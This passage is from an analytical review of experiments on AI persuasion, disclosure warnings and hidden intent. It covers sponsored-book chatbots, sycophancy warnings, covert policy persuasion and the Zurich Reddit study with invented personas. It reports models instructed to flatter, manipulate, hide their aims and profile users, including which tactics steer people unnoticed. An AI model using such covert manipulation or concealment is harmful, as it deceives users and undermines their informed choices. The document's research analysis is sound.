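The differences in the table are adjusted for people's starting beliefs. Costello and colleagues note that they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. They estimate a probability of at least 97% that each of these versions kept at least half of that effect. The Overt result therefore makes it unlikely that announcing the aim halves persuasion about conspiracy theories, but it is quite consistent with the 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, which would be about 3 points here.

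People in the Overt condition learned only that the AI would try to change their minds, without the other disclosures on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card. The small difference in belief is consistent with a bare statement of the aim having less effect than the full card, but this is hard to establish because the topic also changed.

Knowing a persuader's motive may be more useful for judging arguments about policy than claims about conspiracies. Whether a steel beam can weaken in a fire is a factual question, and a good answer is just as good if the speaker wants to persuade. But a case for or against the death penalty depends largely on which considerations the speaker includes, and knowing the motive helps people judge what might be missing. In the same experiment, conspiracy belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which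 suggests that most of the effect came from the evidence. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

### Warnings about a model that flatters

Flattery is another form of influence that users may not notice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. This is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

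One group saw no label, while the others saw one in a banner above the chat throughout the eight-turn conversation. The shortest label identified the chatbot as AI. A longer one added that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong, and the longest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. After the chat, participants rated the chatbot, judged how much they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

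The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither warning had a statistically significant effect on people's belief that they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reliably reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. They cite Marvel and Ju, who similarly found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering models produce in political discussions.

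The researchers' conclusion about perceptions is well supported, but the one about influence is less secure. The warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 by which they lowered perceived objectivity. Only the objectivity result is statistically significant, which is weak evidence of a gap between perception and influence. Before the study, the researchers had decided to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20, so that result is undecided by the researchers' own rule. For willingness to repair the conflict, the data ruled out such an improvement with the longest warning but not with the shorter one.

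Every participant in this experiment talked with the flattering model. Without a comparison group that talked with an ordinary model, the experiment can't show how much influence there was to remove, so an effect of 0.09 could be a trivial or a sizeable part of that influence.

### Warning people before or during the chat

A warning given before a conversation may have lost its effect by the time someone needs it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested warnings given at different moments to 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten set points the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or praising one of two brands and barely describing the other. The researchers used most of the choices that followed to measure whether people accepted the chatbot's suggestion.

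| Warning | Followed the chatbot's steer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing before the chat | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alert during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

The alerts came from a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked when a separate model detected a tactic. Only the dismissable alert reduced compliance significantly compared with no warning. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Half of the people who got no warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts.

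With 30 people in each group, the study can't establish the best moment for a warning. The gap of about 6 points between a briefing and a dismissable alert could easily be due to chance, and so could the apparent drawback of a compulsory reply. The briefing and the alerts also differed in more than timing, because the briefing was general and the alerts were specific to the message on the screen.

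Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissable alerts changed what people did but did not make them more likely to flag a message or to report manipulation afterwards. The alerts also went off about four times per person where the researchers had not planned a tactic, so some of the resistance may have been a general reluctance to take the chatbot's suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken a chatbot's promotion of products.

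### What separates the warnings that worked?

Expressing each result as a share of the average shift without a warning makes the persuasion experiments easier to compare. A negative number means people moved further with the warning than without it. The shares for the even-handed notice and the two conspiracy conditions are approximate because they come from dividing the published difference and its interval by the average shift without a warning.

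| What people learned | Study | Subject | Share of the shift removed | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Housing and 15 political topics | 46% | 33% to 58% |
| The model leans towards the other party (strong version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| The model leans towards the other party (lighter version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | 23% | 9% to 35% |
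| No system is perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| The AI will try to change your mind | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs | 16% | −23% to 56% |
| The exchange is a debate | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs | −6% | −45% to 33% |

Whether a warning attributes a motive or slant to the model probably matters more than whether it is about one specific chatbot. Orchinik and Rand's general warning and the even-handed notice both describe language models as a class, and both came before a chat with GPT-4.1 (for the notice, in the housing experiment). The warning removed nearly half of the shift, and the notice removed almost none. The most likely reason is that people who read the warning learned that a model can have a motive, while those who read the notice learned that developers try to make models fair and don't always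 succeed, which is about as much reassurance as warning. The party warnings attributed a slant to the model and worked. A plain AI label implies neither a motive nor a slant, and it had no effect in the policy experiments.

How long people see the warning doesn't explain the pattern either. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning before the conversation, while the flattery banner stayed on screen throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest generic warnings fail because people assume the danger applies to others. That may be true of flattery, but it can't be true in general, because a generic warning did work against political persuasion.

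A more promising explanation is whether the model opposes or supports the user's own view. A persuader on housing policy or the minimum wage argues against what the target believes, and a warned target can argue back, as the transcripts in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study show. A flattering model takes the user's side, so resisting it would mean arguing against one's own account of a quarrel, and the warning gives users no arguments for doing so. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their labels left people feeling just as understood and cared for, which fits this explanation. However, no experiment has yet given the same warning to users of a model that argues and users of a model that agrees.

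The Overt condition named an aim and had no detectable effect, which is evidence against the idea that motive matters most. The evidence is weak, because the interval runs from a small gain in persuasion to a loss of more than half. People may also have thought the aim was benign. Telling them that an AI will try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory reveals that it disagrees with them, but not that it will withhold information. Orchinik and Rand told participants explicitly that a model might select information to favour one side, which may be more useful to know.

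## What happens when the model is told to conceal its aim?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report that when a shopping chatbot was told to hide its promotion of certain books, people noticed the promotion less often but also chose those books less often. When the chatbot could use any persuasive method, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% when it had to avoid suspicion.

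Instructing a model to conceal its aim is different from not telling the target about it. Suppose a chatbot is trying to persuade Dana to support new flats. If experimenters leave Dana uninformed, the chatbot can argue as it would have otherwise. If they instruct it to hide its aim, it has to write something different. For example, it might concede that parking will get harder, or present itself as undecided, before it brings up the figures on rents.

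The policy experiments described so far can't show the effect of telling a model to conceal its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues that told the models not to reveal their goal but still allowed them to argue plainly for one side. Salvi and colleagues varied both what people knew and how carefully the model had to hide its aim.

### A chatbot that promotes sponsored books

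The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each had to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive after the study. In the chat versions, participants told one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, what they wanted. The model searched the catalogue and showed them five books at a time. The software randomly marked one of the five as sponsored, so the sponsored book was on average no better a match than the others. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

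| Version | What participants learned | Instructions to the model | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | Nothing | No model; sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Nothing | Ignore sponsorship; the sponsored book comes first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, open-ended persuasion | Nothing | Persuade strongly, and never mention sponsorship | 61.2% | 17.9% |
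| Chat, warning and labels | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Persuade strongly, and disclose sponsorship | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | Nothing | Persuade without raising suspicion, and keep descriptions similar in length | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the models to persuade. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any version.

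Both the open-ended and the subtle instructions forbade the model to mention sponsorship or its persuasive intent, so the open-ended version was not an honest counterpart to the subtle one. The subtle version also required the model to keep people from noticing. The open-ended instructions told the model not to be afraid to be explicit, while the subtle ones told it to be subtle instead. Some of the 20.5-point difference may therefore come from the model arguing less forcefully, although it is hard to see how a model could push hard and stay subtle.

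Salvi and colleagues ran the first three versions in January 2026 and the last two in February, and they randomly assigned people only within each month. The participants in the two months could have differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 20 points. The comparison between the labelled and subtle versions doesn't have this problem. People chose sponsored books 14.8 percentage points more often when the chatbot promoted them openly and forcefully than when it did so secretly and gently.

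### What the labels changed

The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those already common in online shopping are far from sufficient. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the labels have no effect.

Open-ended persuasion had raised the share by 34.4 points compared with placement alone, so the labels removed an estimated 17% of that effect. The published 95% interval for the labels' effect, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a 15.2-point reduction in the share to a 3.8-point increase. If we treat the 34.4 points as exact, the labels could have removed as much as 44% of the persuasion effect, still less than the roughly 52% that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card removed in policy conversations.

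Readers can tell from a "Sponsored" label which book has a backer, but not that the model is playing down the other four books, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr named the chatbot's method on their card. The bookshop model occasionally used the label to its advantage by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. Otherwise it used much the same tactics as in the version without labels.

### Why subtlety cost influence

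Salvi and colleagues used three other models to identify eleven persuasive tactics in the book descriptions, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the open-ended version, the persuading models connected the sponsored book to the person's own tastes more often than they did the other books, by 65 percentage points. They more often gave the other books caveats or warnings (by 55 points) and flat, minimal descriptions (by 42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

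In an invented example, a reader asks for a crime novel set in a small town. The chatbot describes the sponsored book as gripping and perfect for someone who enjoys slow-building suspense. It calls the second book a mystery set in Maine and warns that some readers find the third one slow. Each description might be defensible by itself, but together they make only the sponsored book attractive.

The model treated sponsored and other books more evenly in the subtle version. The gap fell to 33 points for personal appeals, 38 for caveats and 8 for flat descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer, even though the researchers asked for similar lengths.

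Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books were the two tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for all eleven tactics, the difference between open-ended and subtle persuasion shrank from 20.5 points to 8.8. The models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the difference. But it suggests that the trade-off may arise because the uneven descriptions that steer people well are also what a suspicious reader could spot.

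The subtle chatbot did not clearly increase the share of people who chose a sponsored book without noticing the promotion. In the open-ended version, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias, so at least about 39% chose one without reporting bias. In the subtle version, that figure was at most 40.7%, the total share who chose a sponsored book. If reporting bias were unrelated to book choice, the figures would be about 48% for open-ended persuasion and 35% for subtle persuasion. A seller would therefore need another reason to prefer the subtle chatbot, such as avoiding complaints or a regulator's attention.

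This trade-off may be specific to the experiment's instructions. Salvi and colleagues prompted the models to be subtle but did not train them for it. A model trained on thousands of conversations to persuade without raising suspicion might lose less influence.

### How many people noticed?

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored, so someone who picked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Everyone who reported no bias scored zero. Each version's detection score is the average across all its participants.

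The score combines noticing a bias with identifying its direction, and it is easier to interpret when these are separate.

| Version | Reported any bias | Average accuracy among those who did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat, open-ended persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat, warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% |

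Most people in the persuasion versions reported no bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. On the search page, people who reported bias did little better than guessing. The share reporting bias was not significantly higher in the subtle version than on the search page, but those who reported it in the subtle version were right 68% of the time, which suggests that many of them had noticed a real bias.

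The labelled version raises doubts about the question on bias. Those participants had read that the chatbot would promote some books and saw "Sponsored" beside each one, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, but it is unlikely that so many did. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's recommendations. People may instead have known the chatbot was promoting a book but not called it biased because they thought its advice was fair.

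In either case, the question misses some people who knew about the promotion, and it may also have done so in the other versions. The 9.5% score for subtle persuasion may therefore overstate how many people were fooled. It is better evidence that the subtle chatbot was harder to detect than the open-ended one. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and the general public might be less alert.

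### What people did when they learned the aim afterwards

Before the debriefing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, since people it had steered were as willing to keep their books as anyone else. But about two-thirds of people in every version preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most participants don't seem to have been strongly attached to their choice, whether or not the chatbot had influenced it.

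The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same exchange again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions. It fell by 3.2 points in the placement-only chat and by 1.2 points on the search page, the only change that was not statistically significant.

Salvi and colleagues describe these changes as modest, and most people who had kept their book did keep it again. But a fall of 5 percentage points is larger than it sounds because only 38% had kept the book in the first place. In the open-ended version, roughly one in six people who had kept their book now took the dollar (26 of about 152), while five people switched the other way. The 152 include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider, so the share who switched may have been higher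 among those who had chosen a sponsored one.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. They already knew which books had sponsors, so something else in the debriefing must have mattered. They may have learned only then how hard the chatbot had tried to influence them. They may also have reacted to the description of the study as research on manipulation, which could make keeping the book feel like admitting they had been fooled.

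Nobody could exchange their book for one of the other four, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen differently if they had known about the promotion.

### Would this carry over to policy views?

People are probably easier to steer when choosing a book than when discussing a policy. The five books all came from the person's own request, and most readers have no firm opinion about a novel they haven't read, but someone discussing rent control or the death penalty may already have a view and reasons to defend it. Participants in the bookshop also had to choose something, so the model could succeed by making the other four books look dull. A chat about one policy has no such alternatives, although the model can leave out the arguments against it. MindGames is closer to the bookshop in this respect because it has three competing proposals.

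Hiding the aim is also easier in a shop. People expect an assistant to recommend some books more warmly than others, so a sponsored title can pass as an honest recommendation. A chatbot that keeps giving Dana arguments for the flats makes its aim obvious, even if it never mentions having instructions. To hide its aim, it would have to discuss both sides and slightly favour the flats. Such a chatbot might persuade less than one that argues openly, as in the bookshop, or it might persuade more because it seems fair. None of the policy experiments described so far compared the two approaches.

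The results are also in different units. Salvi and colleagues counted choices, while most policy studies measure how far people move on a scale. A 20-percentage-point difference in the share of people choosing a book can't be converted into points of support for a policy.

### Manipulative tactics with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested a different instruction with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. In the public policy part of their study, 3,603 people discussed or read about an issue such as facial recognition by the police, work requirements for Medicaid or a national minimum wage in India. In both groups that talked with the model, it had a hidden goal of winning participants over to one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one group. With the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant,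 which is hard to reconcile with having to hide the goal.

The comparison group also read cards that argued for only one side, which the researchers presented as summaries of opinions from top Google search results. No group learned of the goal before giving its final answers. The study therefore can't show whether revealing the goal would have weakened the model's influence.

Another model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. These rates are approximate. The checking model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases. Such errors are unlikely, though, to explain a more than threefold difference.

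The table gives odds ratios that compare each AI group with the people who read cards, so figures above 1 favour the model.

| Outcome | Told to use manipulative tactics | Given only the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already neutral or on the model's side, and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Started on the other side and crossed the midpoint | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
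| Agreed to sign a petition for the model's side | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a group on the model's side | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |

Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the differences between the two versions were not statistically significant. For people who started on the other side, the results imply that instructions to manipulate multiplied the odds of crossing the midpoint by about 1.15, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5. The tactics could therefore have been mildly counterproductive or moderately useful.

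Some tactics may have cancelled each other out. Across the study, Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the model might have resorted to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting. They also did not correct these results for the number of tests.

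On the other topics, the manipulative instructions sometimes made the model more successful, both at strengthening people's existing investment preferences and at changing their preferences between two health supplements. The policy result therefore doesn't show that manipulative tactics are generally ineffective.

Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot had been balanced and objective, but not whether they had worked out its hidden goal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating in the policy conversations was 3.70 when the model had only the goal and 3.50 when it also had instructions to manipulate. With about 1,190 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People apparently noticed something about the more manipulative version, but on average they still leaned towards rating it balanced.

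### Hidden incentives in everyday advice and moral judgements

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in conversations where people sought everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. They had 1,035 people from Britain and the United States talk with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that could harm the user, such as encouraging unnecessary spending or dependence on the chatbot. In others, the hidden incentive was meant to help, for example by pointing out cheaper options. The rest had no hidden incentive.

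Harmful incentives moved people's beliefs by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, while helpful incentives had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that many people already agreed with the helpful message and could not move much further toward it. If so, the difference is not evidence that harmful persuasion is inherently more powerful. The results don't show how many people noticed the incentive.

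Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions, in which a model with only a hidden objective influenced people almost as much as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. This resembles the DeepMind study's result for public policy and suggests that a capable model may need little more than a goal to influence people.

The clearest claim that people don't notice a chatbot's hidden aim comes from a study of moral judgements, but the evidence for it is weak. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. In four five-minute conversations, a chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. In four others, a chatbot discussed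 neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

On a 9-point scale, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot tried to lower it and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot tried to raise it. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Extreme ratings usually drift towards the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because a person can realise that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. It is also unclear what "convincing" means in a conversation about whether someone prefers cats or dogs. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their rating, and in which direction, would have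 been a much better test.

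## Does hidden persuasion work outside a single assigned conversation?

In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy hardly changed those views. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view whenever the policy came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, overtly persuasive conversation.

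After eight weeks, the stealth chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the stealth chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

Fixed opinions are unlikely to explain why stealth persuasion failed, because overt persuasion moved participants from the same pool about as much as the assigned chats described earlier did. If the three groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the stealth effect would extend roughly 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, depending on how closely people's final attitudes followed their initial ones. The true effect could be zero, but it is unlikely to be more than about a third of the overt effect.

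### What a small average can hide

Suppose Dana uses such a chatbot for eight weeks, mostly for recipes and work emails. One evening she asks whether to renew her lease, and the chatbot remarks that rents rise more slowly in cities that build flats near stations. She may never ask another question that lets it bring up housing policy.

The 0.034 effect is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including people who seldom or never raised the policy, so its meaning depends on how often the topic came up. If one participant in ten had an exchange as persuasive as the overt conversation and the others saw no arguments, the average would be 0.036. That would mean stealth persuasion works well but opportunities for it are rare. If everyone saw the arguments, they moved on average only about a tenth as far as people in the overt conversation, which would mean stealth persuasion is weak.

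Chat logs could help separate these explanations. People should at first raise the policy equally often with the modified and unmodified chatbots, so researchers can compare the views of those who raised it in each group. A clear difference would mean that hidden persuasion works when the person brings up the policy.

### Why this is not a test of hidden against revealed intent

In Kalla's figures, the chatbot had nine-tenths less influence when it hid its aim, but the groups differed in several other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to hiding the aim alone.

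| | Stealth group | Overt group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of argument | Depended on how often the policy came up | A whole persuasive conversation |
| Timing | Spread over eight weeks | Once, after a period with the unmodified chatbot |
| Choice of topic | Arose from the participant's own use | Assigned by the researcher |
| Style of argument | Discreet | Open |

Any of these could produce a large gap. Timing matters because persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect had disappeared after a month, so a remark from the first week may have had little influence by the end.

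Kalla calls the conversations in existing survey experiments "overtly persuasive", but in most of those experiments the researchers did not tell people the model's aim. The phrase therefore seems to mean that the chatbot argues openly for one side, not that people are told what it has been instructed to do. If so, an overt conversation could still involve hidden intent in the sense used for the other experiments.

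Kalla's result is compatible with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that people changed their views more when they didn't know the aim, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had a conversation, and the experiment measured the effect of disclosing its aim. Kalla's mostly measured the difference between having such a conversation and occasionally coming across an argument.

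A cleaner field test would give two groups the same modified chatbot for eight weeks and tell only one group that the chatbot will argue against their view on the policy. Both groups would have the same chances to encounter its arguments until the warned group began to avoid the subject. That avoidance would be worth measuring because people can avoid the subject outside an experiment too.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

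People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling the forum's users or moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses 1,532 of these comments from 1,515 discussions.

The researchers' system drafted sixteen replies to each post. A language model compared the drafts in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers used three methods to write the drafts. The first was generic. The second tailored replies to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model guessed from their earlier posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned a "delta", the mark users give to a comment that changed their view.

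Some accounts also used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them.

According to Jaidka and Ahmed's introduction, the experiment had already ended when the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. The backlash therefore came too late to stop the experiment, although Jaidka and Ahmed call it "discontinued" and their abstract says that it stopped after an ethical backlash. The backlash did affect publication. The university told Research Live that the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment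 "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed used a Llama model to label the comments and found references to identity in 67% of them. In 46%, the account attributed a characteristic such as religion, age or nationality to the other user, and in 43% it claimed an identity of its own. One account said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

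About 75% of the AI accounts' comments appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience. Nearly all (93%) contained some disagreement or correction, and 73% also conceded something. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and the ones that do rely mainly on experience. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts argued in a distinctly different way from people, but they did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions.

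The figure for bringing up identity is probably too high. Jaidka and Ahmed define this category as references to the other person's characteristics, but one of their examples counts the word "teenagers" in a comment about why teenagers seek mental health diagnoses. They also claim that confirmation bias was "especially prevalent", which doesn't fit their counts well. It appears in 24% of comments, making it the fifth most common of eight biases. The most common bias, at 44%, was relying on vivid cases to judge how common something is.

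This evidence doesn't show which tactics worked. According to public reports, individual accounts received 6 to 12 deltas, but the archive doesn't record which method or model produced each comment. A delta is also a public gesture in a forum that values open-mindedness, and nobody asked the posters later whether they still held the new view.

The experiment also differs from the others in what it hid. People who post on r/changemyview expect replies that try to change their minds, so the basic persuasive aim was not hidden. The posters did not know that an AI was replying, that it might have a profile of them, that a model had picked the reply for its persuasiveness, or that they were in a study.

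Hiding the AI's identity probably mattered more here than in the policy experiments, where AI labels made almost no difference. An argument about tax revenue can be just as good when a machine makes it, but a survivor's testimony has no value if the survivor was invented. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't deal with such systems and that auditors should examine how the systems build credibility. They may be right about borrowed statistics, but an AI label would have revealed that the biographies were invented.

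### Was it justified?

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They told the moderators that they had tested persuasion "in an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In a Reddit comment quoted in a report held by the AI Incident Database, they added that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". The university told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal.

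The forum's users had asked for counter-arguments, which is the researchers' best point, but they had asked under rules that promised human ones. The moderators' statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), calls the forum "a decidedly human space" and objects that users never signed up for profiling. Someone who invites strangers to challenge their opinion has not agreed to let a machine guess their ethnicity and invent a rape to win them over. The manual check is not very reassuring either, since the reviewers let the invented personas through.

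Hidden intent in the laboratory raises a similar problem, but laboratory studies have safeguards that the Reddit experiment lacked. Participants know they are in a study and can leave it, and the researchers explain the deception soon afterwards. On Reddit, the researchers contacted the moderators, who announced the experiment to users about six weeks later. Some users may never have seen the announcement.

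The harm also extends to people who never received a reply from a bot. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked on Bluesky whether members would now trust that they were not talking with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. The moderators argued against publishing the study, which they thought would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

Oversight was also weak. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*) that its ethics committee had recommended that the researchers provide a better justification, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.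 These recommendations were not legally binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand.

The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models on downloaded posts from the same forum. This method deceives no one, but it can't show how people respond to a live reply they believe is human, so the researchers were right that a gap existed. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, offers a better alternative. People can agree in advance to a type of secret without learning its details, so the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for a study. The reader expected most to refuse, but added that this is never an acceptable reason not to ask.

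### Do survey experiments overstate real influence?

Kalla concludes that they probably do, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He draws on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which he, Chen and colleagues had used in 2025. A person must do both to be persuaded, and in a survey experiment nearly everyone receives the message because the researchers pay them to.

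Figures from outside such experiments suggest that few people start a political conversation with an AI. In a November 2026 essay, Tadepalli reports that during that year's American midterm elections, 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its texting chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people, or about 0.9%, were willing to talk politics with an AI.

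Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that volunteers are easier to persuade because they probably hold their views less firmly and trust the chatbot by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder.

Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But advertisements may not persuade people the way conversations do, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. But the report covers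 only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be harder to find.

The counterargument is that persuasion can matter even when most people ignore it, if it is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. That estimate already includes the cost of reaching people, so low attention alone doesn't refute it. Kalla also worked on a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

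Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If all 17,000 had a conversation as effective as Kalla's overt one, about 3,600 would change their answer to a yes-or-no question. That is only 0.36% of the people texted, but it could decide a very close race. This estimate is high, since many replies would be brief and the effect would fade, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of debaters and canvassers. Because the effect fades, the campaign would do best to send its texts shortly before the vote.

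Survey experiments could also miss some kinds of influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The study compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that moved attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most, so a small shift in opinion doesn't rule out a larger effect on what people do. But the researchers had assigned people to these conversations too, so the objection about attention still applies.

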